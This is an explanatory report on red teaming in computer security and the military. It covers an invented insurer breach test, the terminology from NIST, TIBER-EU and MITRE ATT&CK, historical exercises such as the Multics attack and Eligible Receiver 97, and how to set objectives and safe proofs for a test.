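# Red teaming: simulated attacks with a goal, from military practice to AI testing

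## What a red team is and how it differs from other security tests

A red team is a group authorised to simulate an adversary's attack on an organisation or system in order to improve its defence. The practice grew out of military planning and is now common in computer security, where a red team tries to break into an organisation's network and sometimes its buildings. AI developers have since adopted the term for tests of their models. The red team gives whoever commissioned it an account of how far a realistic attack got, what stopped it, and who noticed.

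### An invented test, from start to finish

Suppose a regional insurer with 900 employees wants to know whether a criminal gang could steal its customers' files. The board hires four outside specialists as the red team. Inside the company, only the head of security, the lawyer and an operations manager know about the test.

The operations manager plants fifty false customer records in the claims database, each with a hidden mark. The red team succeeds if it copies those records out of the building. The team agrees to act like a gang that steals files and demands payment for not publishing them, with money and patience but no inside help. It may send deceptive messages to office staff but may not contact anyone at home. It must leave the system that pays out claims alone and stop at once if the head of security phones.

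For the first two weeks, the red team only reads the company's website, its job adverts and the public profiles of its staff. Then it writes to twelve employees about a fake change to the holiday-booking system. Two of them report the message to the help desk, which thanks them but doesn't alert anyone else. A third types a password into a fake login page, and the red team uses it to get into the company's systems.

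The stolen account cannot open the claims database. The team looks around for nine days, finds a maintenance password in an old document on a shared drive, and uses it to open the database. An analyst sees the maintenance account log in at three in the morning and opens a ticket, but closes it, assuming the login is part of the nightly backup. The next night the team copies the fifty records. Four days later another analyst wonders why a maintenance account is reading customer files and cuts off its access.

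The head of security tells the analysts that it was a test. The red team removes the programs it installed, hands over a list of every account it used and writes its report. In the last week, attackers and defenders sit in one room and repeat the three o'clock login until a new alarm detects it. The insurer changes the maintenance password, but the closed ticket is the more useful finding. Nobody had given the analysts a timetable of the backup jobs, so a login in the middle of the night looked normal to them, and no inspection of the database server would have revealed that.

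### The teams and the terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently defines a *red team* in its public glossary as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. According to the entry, the group's purpose is to improve cybersecurity by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A red team should therefore report which defences worked as well as which attacks succeeded.

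NIST took the wording from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems. It warns on the front page of its own *Glossary* against treating the entries as "official" or "preferred", which is fair because usage varies a good deal.

The blue team is the people who defend the target, in this case the insurer's analysts. They often do not know that a test is under way. An older NIST entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, also uses "blue team" for specialists who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. The control team is the few insiders who know about the test, manage its risks and can stop it. *What is TIBER-EU?*, the European Central Bank (ECB) introduction to the European scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, uses the term this way. The NIST entry also mentions a white team, a neutral group that referees an exercise. A control team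 differs from a white team because it belongs to the target and leads the test.

In the insurer's test, the fifty marked records were the objective, or flag, which is the concrete result the red team must reach. The description of the patient gang was the adversary profile, which covers an attacker's aims, resources, knowledge and usual methods. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what the red team may do, to whom and when, and on what stops the test. Social engineering means deceiving or persuading people into giving access or information. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password or get someone to open a harmful file.

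Dwell time is how long an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. At the insurer it was two weeks, from the password theft until the analyst cut off the account. If the company had cared only about what happens after a break-in, it could have given the red team an ordinary employee's account on the first day. In this kind of test, which testers call an assumed breach, the red team starts inside the network and spends no time getting in.

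### Scans, penetration tests and purple teaming

Companies sell several kinds of work as security testing, and a buyer who asks for one may well receive another. They differ in whether there is one overall goal, whether the testers imitate a particular adversary, whether the defenders know about the test, and whether anyone tests how the defenders respond.

| | One overall goal? | A particular adversary? | Do the defenders know? | Is their response tested? |
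|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | No, it produces a list of weaknesses | No | Usually | No |
| Penetration test | Usually not, beyond finding weaknesses that an attacker could use | Seldom | Usually | Seldom |
| Red team test | Yes | Yes | Usually not, apart from the control team | Yes |
| Purple teaming | Varies, often one step of an attack at a time | Often the one from an earlier red team test | Yes | They practise it openly, without surprise |

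A vulnerability scan is the simplest of these tests. NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* defines it as a technique for identifying the computers on a network, their attributes and associated weaknesses. Software does most of the scanning. A scan of the insurer might have found an unpatched server, but it would not have revealed anything about the help desk.

A penetration test searches for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system, usually without secrecy or a single overall goal. It needs skilled people to work out whether an attacker could use a weakness. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, the standard method begins with full knowledge of the system. The testers study it, list its likely weak points and then try them. This is a good way to find many flaws in one place. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls such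 tests detailed and useful, but says they often look at a single system in isolation and do not cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

The goal changes how the testers spend their time. A penetration tester who finds one way into a system keeps looking for others, because the client wants them all, while a red team uses the first way in to pursue its goal and may never find the rest. A red team's report is therefore a poor inventory of flaws, and a client who needs one is better served by a penetration test. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes the target as the organisation's missions or business processes. For the insurer, that meant the keeping of customers' files, whatever route the red team took to reach them.

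The adversary profile also stops testers from simply using the methods they like best, which may have little to do with how the client's likely attackers work. The ECB's framework therefore requires intelligence about the attackers likely to target the particular firm, and the red team bases its plan on that intelligence.

Secrecy helps a test measure the response to an attack, because analysts who know that an attack is coming this week will look more closely at a login at three in the morning. The ECB keeps its tests secret from the blue team because they have to measure how well the organisation detects and responds to an attack, as well as how well it keeps attackers out. Still, secrecy is more a matter of practice than of definition. NIST's definition of a red team does not mention it, and in the older NIST entry the blue team defends itself under rules that a referee has set, which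 it could do while knowing about the exercise.

In 2022 a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large critical-infrastructure organisation with many sites. According to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), the team moved from site to site and came close to sensitive business systems, until a demand for a second proof of identity kept it out of one of them. A penetration test of that system alone would have ended there with a favourable result. The red team also found that the organisation never detected it, even when the testers deliberately tried to set off a response. That outcome is hard to call a pass or a fail, and the ECB does not grade its own tests that way.

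Purple teaming means red and blue teams working openly together, usually to improve detection during or after a test. The last week at the insurer was purple teaming. It is compulsory under the European scheme, where the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires an exercise within ten weeks of the end of the active attack. The two teams can then examine weaknesses the test uncovered, other steps the attackers might have taken, and anything there was no chance to try. The guidance also allows a limited form in the middle of a test as a last resort, for instance when the blue team has so clearly caught the red team that the test can no longer be kept secret. But the ECB does not accept purple teaming as a replacement for the secret phase, because defenders who are helping to stage an attack cannot show whether they would have noticed it.

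People don't always use these terms consistently. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions. In one, assessors work from all available documentation, while in another they mimic real-world attacks, which sounds much like a red team. NIST's catalogue of safeguards lists red team exercises as an enhancement of penetration testing. European Union law calls its compulsory tests of financial firms "threat-led penetration tests", though they are red team tests on all four counts. Anyone drawing up a contract would therefore do better to include the answers to the four questions than to rely on the name of the service.

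### The stages of an attack

The attack on the insurer had five stages: gathering information, getting in, moving inside, reaching the objective, and leaving. The ECB's framework gives an example method that divides the early stages further. It begins with reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the means of attack for this target), delivery (launching it) and exploitation (breaking in). Next come control and movement, and then actions on target, where the red team captures its flags.

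That list has no stage for leaving. Some intruders never mean to leave, and a criminal who does may not care what state the network is in afterwards. A hired team has to clean up, because a forgotten program or a password that still works could let in another intruder.

Dividing up an attack like this is useful mainly for finding where the defenders could have stopped it. The insurer had at least three chances before the records were gone: when two employees reported the message, during the nine days in which the red team used a stolen account to move around the network, and when the login took place at night. Finding that the help desk received the first warning and did not pass it on is more useful than finding only that the red team got in, because it gives the insurer a specific problem to fix.

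For finer detail, most of the field uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks. MITRE's *Get Started* explains the catalogue's main levels. A tactic is the reason for an action, a technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a procedure is the specific form in which an attacker carried out the technique. When the red team looked for a password at the insurer, its tactic was "credential access", the stealing of account names and passwords, and its technique was searching through stored documents.

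MITRE currently lists fifteen tactics for company networks, and they fit the stages above fairly well:

- Gathering information: reconnaissance and resource development (acquiring what the attack will need).
- Getting in and staying in: initial access, execution of harmful code, and persistence.
- Moving inside: privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions), credential access, discovery, lateral movement from one system to another, and command and control, which means communicating with the captured machines.
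- Reaching the objective: collection of data, exfiltration (stealing it), and impact, which covers manipulation, interruption and destruction.

The remaining two tactics, stealth and defense impairment, can matter at any stage. Attackers use stealth to try to pass for normal activity, and they impair defenses by breaking the tools that defenders use to see what is happening. Until April 2026 the catalogue combined the two as "defense evasion", which is why older accounts list fourteen tactics; MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month records the split. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques under the fifteen tactics, along with entries for 178 groups of attackers.

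A red team can look up what a given group of attackers has done and base its plan on that, which makes an adversary profile much less subjective. Both teams also use the same names for the same actions. After the exercise, the red team lists the techniques it used and the blue team marks the ones it saw, which shows what the blue team missed.

MITRE warns against using the catalogue as a scorecard. Not every technique matters to every organisation. Attackers can carry out most techniques in several ways, so a blue team that detects one version may miss the others. The catalogue also includes only behaviour that somebody has observed and documented, so a team that could detect every entry might still miss an attacker using a new technique.

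### Two senses of the term

Outside computer security, "red team" often has a much wider meaning. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three types in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It used a broad definition because it was looking at the whole defence department.

Surrogate adversaries play the enemy. The board's examples include the opposing forces that army units fight in training, and teams that attack a computer system. Devil's advocates criticise an organisation's plans and assumptions, and sometimes offer alternatives. As an example, the board cited a committee on ballistic missiles that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies but came to different conclusions about the threat. The last type is a source of independent judgement, such as an advisory board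 of experienced outsiders with whom the person in charge can try out ideas.

The board grouped them together because an organisation sets up each of them to challenge its own thinking. It admitted that this was an "expanded" notion and that no sharp line divides red teaming from other management tools. The broad definition is useful for describing a healthy institution, but it is too broad for someone who has to run a test. It includes panels of retired generals and critical memoranda, to which testing concepts such as dwell time and rules of engagement don't apply.

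In security practice, "red team" mostly means a surrogate adversary, and the rest of this report uses the term that way. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call emulating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming. They write about AI red teaming, the adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a system containing one, for security flaws or harmful behaviour. They find that such tests often don't properly imitate an adversary, though what the term should cover in AI is still disputed.

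## How red teaming grew out of military and government practice

### War games and the colour red

Officers played the enemy in training games long before anyone spoke of red teams. In 1812 George Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian nobleman, presented his king with a war game played on a model landscape of porcelain tiles. His son, a junior officer, adapted it for army training, and in 1824 the king ordered a set for every regiment. English speakers call the game by its German name, Kriegsspiel, which means "war game".

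Two teams each commanded an imaginary army on an accurate map. They gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces as he thought real soldiers would have understood the orders, two minutes of battle at a time. The umpire showed only the troops that both sides could see, and he could delay a message or let the enemy intercept it. Dice determined the losses. In 1876, when many officers had tired of the complicated rules, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping them and trusting the umpire's judgement. He kept the umpire and the hidden information, and a secret red team test still depends on something like both.

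Kriegsspiel had no adversary profile, though. The players on both sides were Prussian officers, and nobody asked them to fight like Frenchmen or Austrians.

The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news outlet, traces the names "red team" and "blue team" to this game, but it relies on a modern retelling by the writer Peter Attia and cites no Prussian document. Another explanation is that the red comes from the flags of the Soviet Union and its allies. American war games don't fully match either story. *Being “Red”*, by the historian and naval reservist David Alan Rosenberg, describes games of the 1920s and 1930s in which the US Navy was "Blue" and Japan was "Orange". Americans therefore called their own side blue before the Cold War, and the enemy's colour could depend on the country. In Sigma II-64, a 1964 Pentagon game about Vietnam, the Red Team was the whole hostile side. At times it contained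 a yellow team for China, brown for North Vietnam, black for the Viet Cong and green for the Soviet Union. By then red could simply mean the enemy, as it did on the military maps mentioned in a review of a red-teaming book by NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher.

The earliest documented uses of "red team" date from the United States in the early 1960s. Some come from simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the military. Another comes from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who set up a red team and a blue team to explore which company should receive a contract for an experimental aircraft. His exercise involved no foreign enemy, so the broad sense of the term seems to be about as old as the narrow one.

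### Learning to play somebody else

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, took war games seriously between the world wars. In 1932 it set aside 304 of the 326 days in its academic year for games, exercises and discussion of them. Games against Japan cast doubt on the assumption that the larger American fleet would win easily, and by the early 1930s it was apparent that the fleet might well lose. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific during the Second World War, later wrote that nothing there had been "strange or unexpected".

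Rosenberg points out that Nimitz was talking about strategy and supply. Students at the college had played both sides, on the assumption that Japanese admirals would fight much as American ones did. Rosenberg thinks this contributed to the tactical surprises that the US Navy suffered from Pearl Harbor to Guadalcanal. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the college's archives don't show how much its intelligence department told the players about foreign navies. Assuming that an adversary will think as you do is called mirror imaging.

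By the mid-1970s the Soviet navy had become a serious opponent, and the Americans knew it approached war at sea differently. In April 1976 US naval intelligence therefore sent a permanent opposition team to Newport. The team consisted of a captain who specialised in intelligence, a second officer, a civilian analyst and a secretary. They directed the Soviet side in war games or advised whoever commanded it, stood in for Soviet political leaders, and did their own research on Soviet tactics between games.

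When students or visiting admirals had played Red, the games had often become personal contests in which who won overshadowed everything else. A resident team also had less reason to care about winning and more reason to play its part properly.

### The submarine programme

The navy was already running a quite different kind of red team. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles works as a deterrent only while the enemy can't find it. In the early 1970s the navy set up the SSBN Security Program (SSBN is its abbreviation for such submarines) to look for ways the Soviet Union could put them at risk.

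According to the Defense Science Board, the submarine programme worked from physical principles, examining what was technically feasible and practical at sea rather than Soviet culture or politics. It could correct the belief that the enemy will only do what spies have already seen it do, whereas the Newport team could correct the belief that the enemy thinks like you. The drawback of the programme's approach is that whether an attack is possible gives little indication of whether anyone will try it.

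In the mid-1980s the programme turned to evaluating findings from the intelligence agencies, and later to terrorism and security in port. During the Cold War, success meant that a submarine could survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange. Afterwards, planners thought in days or months. The work also helped the navy's submarine hunters, because a weakness in American submarines could suggest a way to find Soviet ones.

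The board credited the programme's long life largely to seven principles that had hardly changed:

- a strong and widely acknowledged national purpose
- stable and adequate funding
- highly competent people
- access to the details of the target
- independence to criticise
- direct accountability to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management, with the power to correct what the team found
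- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without being subordinate to them

These come from a single programme that lasted, so they can't show which of the seven made it last. The board itself treated access as something to vary from test to test. The missile-defence programme gave some of its red teams very little access. In one scheme at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers at a time had to design countermeasures to the American system without any classified information about it. They used commercial software and electronics and standard machine tools, and often built what they designed. Several of their devices worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. Another team consisted solely of British citizens, who could study foreign sources and unclassified American ones but had no direct contact with the people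 building the defences. Restricting knowledge in this way shows what an attacker with less access might manage. However, the board could not tell whether the Kirtland scheme had had much effect on missile defence.

### Tiger teams and the attack on Multics

Computers became a target for this kind of testing in the 1960s, when several people began to share one machine at the same time. Older computers had run one person's program after another. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), sharing worried the armed services because different users' programs and data now sat together in main memory, and the users worked unseen at terminals in other rooms or buildings. By 1967 RAND had already tried to get around the controls of some early systems for the government. That year Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes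 and protects American ones, told a computer conference that designers had to regard users' programs as hostile.

Willis Ware of RAND then chaired a task force for the Defense Science Board, which delivered a classified report in February 1970. The task force proposed labelling users, terminals and files by level of secrecy, but warned that operating systems were too large to test for every possible condition. Roger Schell, an air force major, complained that the Ware panel had offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". He commissioned another study under the consultant James Anderson, which was ready in October 1972.

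Anderson's panel could draw on the record of "tiger teams", groups of experts who had tried to defeat systems' security controls and had succeeded every time. Because every system failed, the tests were not much help in choosing between systems, and the panel thought that repairing individual flaws was probably futile. It proposed spending $8 million on research into a different design, in which a small "security kernel" would check every attempt by a program to access data. The air force was losing an estimated $100 million a year because it could not safely let people with different clearances share a computer.

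Schell and a lieutenant, Paul Karger, carried out the best-documented attack of the period. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report on it with a commentary. They attacked Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system that industry then offered. The air force wanted to use it at the Pentagon for users with different clearances and had proposed work to strengthen it. Honeywell, the manufacturer, had declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. The attack was meant to provide evidence that it was not, and so to inform the decision on whether to strengthen it.

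Karger and Schell bought computer time on Multics machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Honeywell in Phoenix. Both sites routinely sold time, and the contracts stated that the air force would use it for security testing. The two men had no privileged accounts at either site, but they had the source code, which any user at MIT could read, and a duplicate machine belonging to the air force. Rehearsing on the duplicate let them make mistakes where the targets' operators would not notice. They also erased the traces that the system kept of changed files.

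Besides breaking in, the attackers planted a trap door in the development system at MIT. A trap door is a hidden change that lets someone who knows about it get around a system's protection. Honeywell then distributed the altered software to its customers, and the attackers confirmed that it had reached a machine in the Pentagon basement. The version they planted was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their published report included a hint about it. Nobody found the trap door until roughly a year later, when an unusual error turned up during a security audit at General Motors.

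Karger and Schell's ground rule was to do no real harm. They encrypted their attack programs when they weren't using them, kept decrypted passwords in a safe approved for top-secret papers, and delayed publication until the flaws they described were repaired. They also write that they left no trap doors behind when the work ended. This seems to conflict with the trap door at General Motors, unless they didn't count it because it was disarmed. For several years afterwards, people contacted them about unexplained crashes at MIT, in case another of their trap doors was responsible.

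In 1974 they concluded that Multics was unfit for open use by people with different clearances, though acceptable in a benign setting where everyone held at least a secret clearance. They also thought it a better foundation than its rivals. They warned that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". Honeywell added stronger controls and supplied them to every customer, but Multics was never rebuilt around a security kernel because the air force ended its computer security research in August 1976.

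Looking back in 2002, Karger and Schell thought security had become worse. Newer systems were weaker than Multics and ran in much more exposed environments, and organisations were reassuring themselves by hiring hackers to attack them. Karger and Schell called such tests "utterly useless" for finding a trap door that opens only to a secret key, since the testers don't know the key. They acknowledged in a footnote that penetration tests can find some kinds of flaw, but said a failed attempt shows only that the particular team failed.

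Evaluators usually tested alarm systems by playing them recordings of past attacks. Karger and Schell also argued that it would be more relevant to send in a well-prepared professional who is ready to erase the evidence before an administrator can act. The night-time login at the invented insurer was a modest version of that test.

### Red Cell and the testing of bases

Early in 1984 Vice Admiral James Lyons, who thought the US Navy complacent about terrorism, authorised a unit to stage attacks on the navy's own installations. Commander Richard Marcinko led it and called it Red Cell. He had recently commanded SEAL Team Six, an elite naval commando unit, and thirteen of Red Cell's fourteen members had served in it. Red Cell belonged to the Pentagon and reported directly to Lyons.

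In June 1985 its members took a small boat flying the Soviet flag close enough to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, to photograph the dry docks. They also planted mock explosives in the control room of an attack submarine. That September, at a naval air station in California, they left a stolen weapons carrier full of dummy bombs beside the president's aircraft. Much of the detail about these raids comes from Marcinko's memoir, and the more dramatic parts deserve some caution.

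Red Cell tested what a tiger team at a terminal could not, such as whether a guard would stop a stranger or whether anyone would question an unfamiliar boat. Its position was less secure than the submarine programme's. Its powerful patron, Lyons, left to command the Pacific Fleet in September 1985, and Marcinko later claimed that the promotion was meant to remove his protector. Before Lyons left, Marcinko had quarrelled with the commander at New London. A 1986 exercise at Seal Beach, California, ended in a lawsuit over the treatment of a civilian security chief.

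### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon combined a war game with a real attack on its own computers. The exercise was part of Eligible Receiver, an existing series directed by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The round of 9 to 13 June was the first large one to test the response to an attack on information systems, according to *Eligible Receiver 97*, a declassified set of Department of Defense briefing slides. Five major military commands took part, along with the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Transportation. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a second, heavily censored set of the department's slides, lists "no-notice" crisis planning among the objectives.

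The red team in the Eligible Receiver 97 exercise came from the NSA, under navy captain Michael Sare. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructed the exercise from newly released papers and a video. He reports that the team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to pressure the United States into changing its policies towards them. The journalist Fred Kaplan had earlier described only North Korean and Iranian hackers, who wanted sanctions lifted.

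The slides divide the attack into two phases. The attack on civilian infrastructure was simulated without touching a real power grid. The red team used an assessment of actual weaknesses and knowledge from public sources to describe how attackers could enter power systems through their remote-control equipment and disrupt emergency calls by overloading the telephone network. In the scenario, the resulting trouble would make the public demand government action.

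Kaplan says the imaginary attackers hit eight cities. The map in the slides shows nine places: Chicago, Colorado Springs, Detroit, Fayetteville, Los Angeles, Norfolk, St Louis, Tampa and Oahu. Both counts may be right, because Oahu is an island, not a city.

The attack on military computers was real. The priority targets were the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the commands responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. The red team entered many systems, changed and removed data, made services unavailable, interrupted e-mail and disrupted telephones. All the attacks used "commonly available hacker tools". This restriction was shrewd because nobody could dismiss the result by saying that only the NSA had such software. The team was still not quite comparable to ordinary hackers, since its members worked for the NSA.

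Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 percent of what it had. According to the official video, the red team significantly affected the command and control of US forces. These are mostly the attackers' own judgements, and the slides don't include the number of systems the team entered.

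It is less clear whether the exercise also had a physical phase. Kaplan wrote of three phases but described two. Martelle found papers about a hijacked ship, the *National Pride*, and about attacks on two satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages. These were supposed to coincide with more than a dozen electronic attacks on power systems. Martelle writes in one place that people playing North Korean special forces seized the ship at sea, but in another he describes the slides about the ship as relating "entirely fictional events". The papers show that such attacks were part of the story, but not how many were acted out.

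The main findings concerned the defenders and would not have appeared in a list of unpatched computers. According to the Department of Defense slides, the department had little ability to detect or assess an attack, and no structure for coordinating its defence. Working out who was responsible was very difficult, and national decision-making was too slow to keep up with events. In memos that Martelle summarises, a Marine general added that it was hard to tell a crime from a military attack, which left people unsure whether soldiers or the police should respond.

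The NSA also compiled a list of vulnerabilities. It gave 80 percent of them to the agency that ran the Department of Defense's networks and expected to finish compiling the rest by 1 August. According to the department's slides, technical specialists were to visit all the commands on the target list by 3 July, and later exercises would test the recommended repairs. Work to restore the affected systems was still going on. One senior official, quoted in a National Security Archive summary of later releases, said the exercise was the most "interesting, informative, and challenging" in a long time.

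In February 1998, eight months after Eligible Receiver, real intruders entered military computers through a well-known flaw in a common operating system. The United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials feared a coordinated attack by a state. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two sixteen-year-olds in California, who may have had help from a foreign mentor. The Pentagon code-named the incident Solar Sunrise, and its own review found that the incident had confirmed the red team's results. Warning was still inadequate, and so was the software for detecting intrusions.

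In December 1998 the department created its first joint cyber command, the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. After several reorganisations it became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle says that the exercise led directly to the new command, but he also says that the exercise and Solar Sunrise had both shown that the old arrangements were inadequate, so Solar Sunrise probably deserves some of the credit. Sare, Abernethy and the task force's first commander, General John Campbell, have all campaigned for the release of the papers. The exercise is unusually well documented as a result, though largely through the efforts of people who took part or whose command grew out of it.

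### Growth after 2001, and decline

The attacks of 11 September 2001 increased the demand for people whose job was to imagine what an enemy might do. The CIA formed a Red Cell, unrelated to Marcinko's unit of the same name, to think up ways of attacking the country. The Pentagon had begun to expand its red teaming slightly earlier. In 1999 the army set up an organisation that, among other things, wrote guidance for the opposing forces in its training centres, and in June 2001 the defence secretary's office created a red team for new military concepts. The Defense Science Board wanted more red teaming in 2003, although its chairman described the department's record with red teams as "mixed at best". In Millennium Challenge 2002, for instance, the officer playing the enemy commander had complained about how little freedom he had.

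The Federal Aviation Administration began sending red teams to test airport security after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The tests stopped after September 2001 and resumed in 2003 under a new agency. In 2015 undercover testers got weapons or fake explosives past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

The army's biggest expansion of red teaming followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee that removing members of Saddam Hussein's party from public posts could feed an insurgency. The army responded by founding the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies in 2004 (Gerber, 2026, *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*). It taught officers to recognise bias and challenge assumptions, so its graduates were more like devil's advocates than stand-ins for an enemy. Within a decade, many of the major regional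 and functional commands had red teams. In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued guidance on using independent experts to criticise operations while commanders were still planning them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*.

Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. At the time, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team questioned both assumptions. The planners accepted that the alternatives were possible but had no procedure for turning them into formal plans and were not required to present them to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The team was right to question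 both assumptions, although a former member is more likely to remember its successes than its mistakes.

The army closed the school in 2021. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that the school lost its funding in October of that year and that $2.5 million went to other priorities. Oren counted 235 red-team posts across the active army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve in September 2024. A year later the army removed the designated posts from its divisions, according to an August 2026 article by Garri Hendell in The Forge, an Australian defence publication.

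Gerber blames a shortage of time and money, and a dislike of being challenged. Hendell puts more weight on the army's return from counterinsurgency to preparing for large conventional wars. He argues that a unit at its home base mostly trains for tasks with a clearly defined result and has little daily use for someone who questions the premise. The two explanations are compatible, but neither applies nearly as well to the teams that attack computer networks, and Gerber notes that cyber units have kept using such teams.

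Gerber and Oren both want the planning teams back, in different forms. Gerber would give every planner some training but reserve permanent teams for commands that plan continuously for dangerous contingencies, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Other commands could call in outside reviewers. She would also require planners to show red-team findings to the commander and record their reasons for setting any aside. Oren wants trained people down to the battalion level, and would add the qualification to existing posts so that the army would not need to grow.

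Gerber answers the objection that red teaming slows planning by arguing that a false assumption does less harm if it is discovered in a briefing room than during a war. To those who say the military already plays plenty of war games, she makes the fair point that a plan can do well against an imagined enemy while resting on a mistaken belief about an ally. Oren's evidence for the benefits is weaker, since it consists largely of stories about successful operations. For example, a retired general credits red-team analysis with helping one division in the 1989 invasion of Panama, but there is no comparison with a division that went without it. Gerber at least proposes that the Pentagon study which arrangements work before paying for them.

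## Choosing the goal, the adversary and the starting point

Before the NSA's red team attacked the Pentagon's computers in 1997, the exercise's planners decided which commands it would target, whose hackers it would imitate and what tools it could use. A company that commissions a red team has to make much the same decisions, and they largely determine what the test can reveal. A skilled team with a badly chosen goal can spend three months inside a network without answering the question its client cares about.

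### From a worry to an objective

Suppose the directors of a bank ask, "Could someone steal our customer data?" That question is too vague for a red team to test. "Someone" could be a criminal gang or a bored clerk. "Steal" could mean looking up one footballer's balance or copying every file, and the bank probably keeps customer data in dozens of places.

The control team can turn the worry into an objective in four steps:

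1. Name the function that matters. Here it is the running of customers' accounts.
2. Find the systems behind it. The bank has a main customer database, a nightly backup of it, and a program that branch staff use to look people up.
3. Name the act that would do the harm, which is copying records in bulk to a place the bank doesn't control.
4. Choose harmless proof that the act was possible. The control team adds 200 invented customers to the database, each with a hidden mark.

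The objective might then read: "Within twelve weeks, copy at least 100 of the 200 marked records, from the database or any copy of it, to an agreed server outside the bank, without opening the files of real customers." Each part prevents a later dispute about whether the team succeeded. For example, records taken from the backup count, because the objective includes any copy of the database. The minimum of 100 rules out a photograph of one record on a screen, since the branch program may let any clerk look up a single customer but let nobody export a hundred.

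The marked records also have to be stored among the real ones, behind the same protections. If the control team puts them in a separate folder, the test will measure only how well the bank protects that folder.

A red team may propose a more technical goal, such as taking over a network administrator's account. This is a useful milestone but a poor objective, because an attacker may fail to reach the data even with an administrator's powers, or may get it without them through a badly designed report screen. Directors will also find it hard to judge how serious a stolen administrator's account is, whereas they know what a hundred stolen customer files would mean.

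The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) also goes from functions to systems to flags. For each flag, the bank has to write down what must happen for the red team to reach it. The template from the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank), *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), calls flags "crown jewels" and asks for wording that senior managers can follow. The term is slightly misleading, because a flag is something the red team has to do, not something the bank owns.

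### Proving harm without causing it

Security specialists sort harm to information into three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means the wrong person sees the information, a loss of integrity means someone changes it wrongly, and a loss of availability means the people who need it can't reach it. Unauthorised access and data theft both breach confidentiality, but they require different proof.

| Objective | Safe proof | What the proof leaves open |
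|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The red team opens a marked record, or reads a code word that the control team left in the system | Whether anything would stop a bulk copy |
| Data theft | It copies marked records to an agreed server outside | Whether a much larger copy would set off an alarm |
| Altered data | It changes an invented customer's details, or a small payment between two accounts opened for the test | Whether later checks would catch a bigger change |
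| Disruption | It shows that it has the permissions needed to stop a system, and goes no further | Whether the system would really fail, and how quickly staff could restore it |

Access is the easiest of the four to prove, but the bank's directors asked about theft, so the red team also has to get the records out. The bank may have software that blocks large outgoing transfers, and a team that only views the records on a screen will never test it. A hundred records might also get past a control that would stop two million. The team can check this by sending out a file of meaningless data as large as the whole database.

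Altered data needs more care, because banking systems pass changes on to one another. A false payment can appear in statements, accounts and reports to regulators before anyone reverses it, so the control team should find out beforehand where the data from its test accounts will go. It is safer for the red team to stop at the last approval screen, but then nobody learns whether the employee who gives the second approval would have objected. If the bank can trace and reverse a small payment between its own test accounts, letting it through is the better test.

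Disruption is the hardest to prove safely. The ECB's example is a bank's internal connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The flag is to demonstrate the "ability" to disrupt that connection, so the red team doesn't have to cause an outage. The example for integrity is looser: "Demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the accounts receivable." A control team that borrows that wording should also specify which accounts the red team may touch and how much money it may move.

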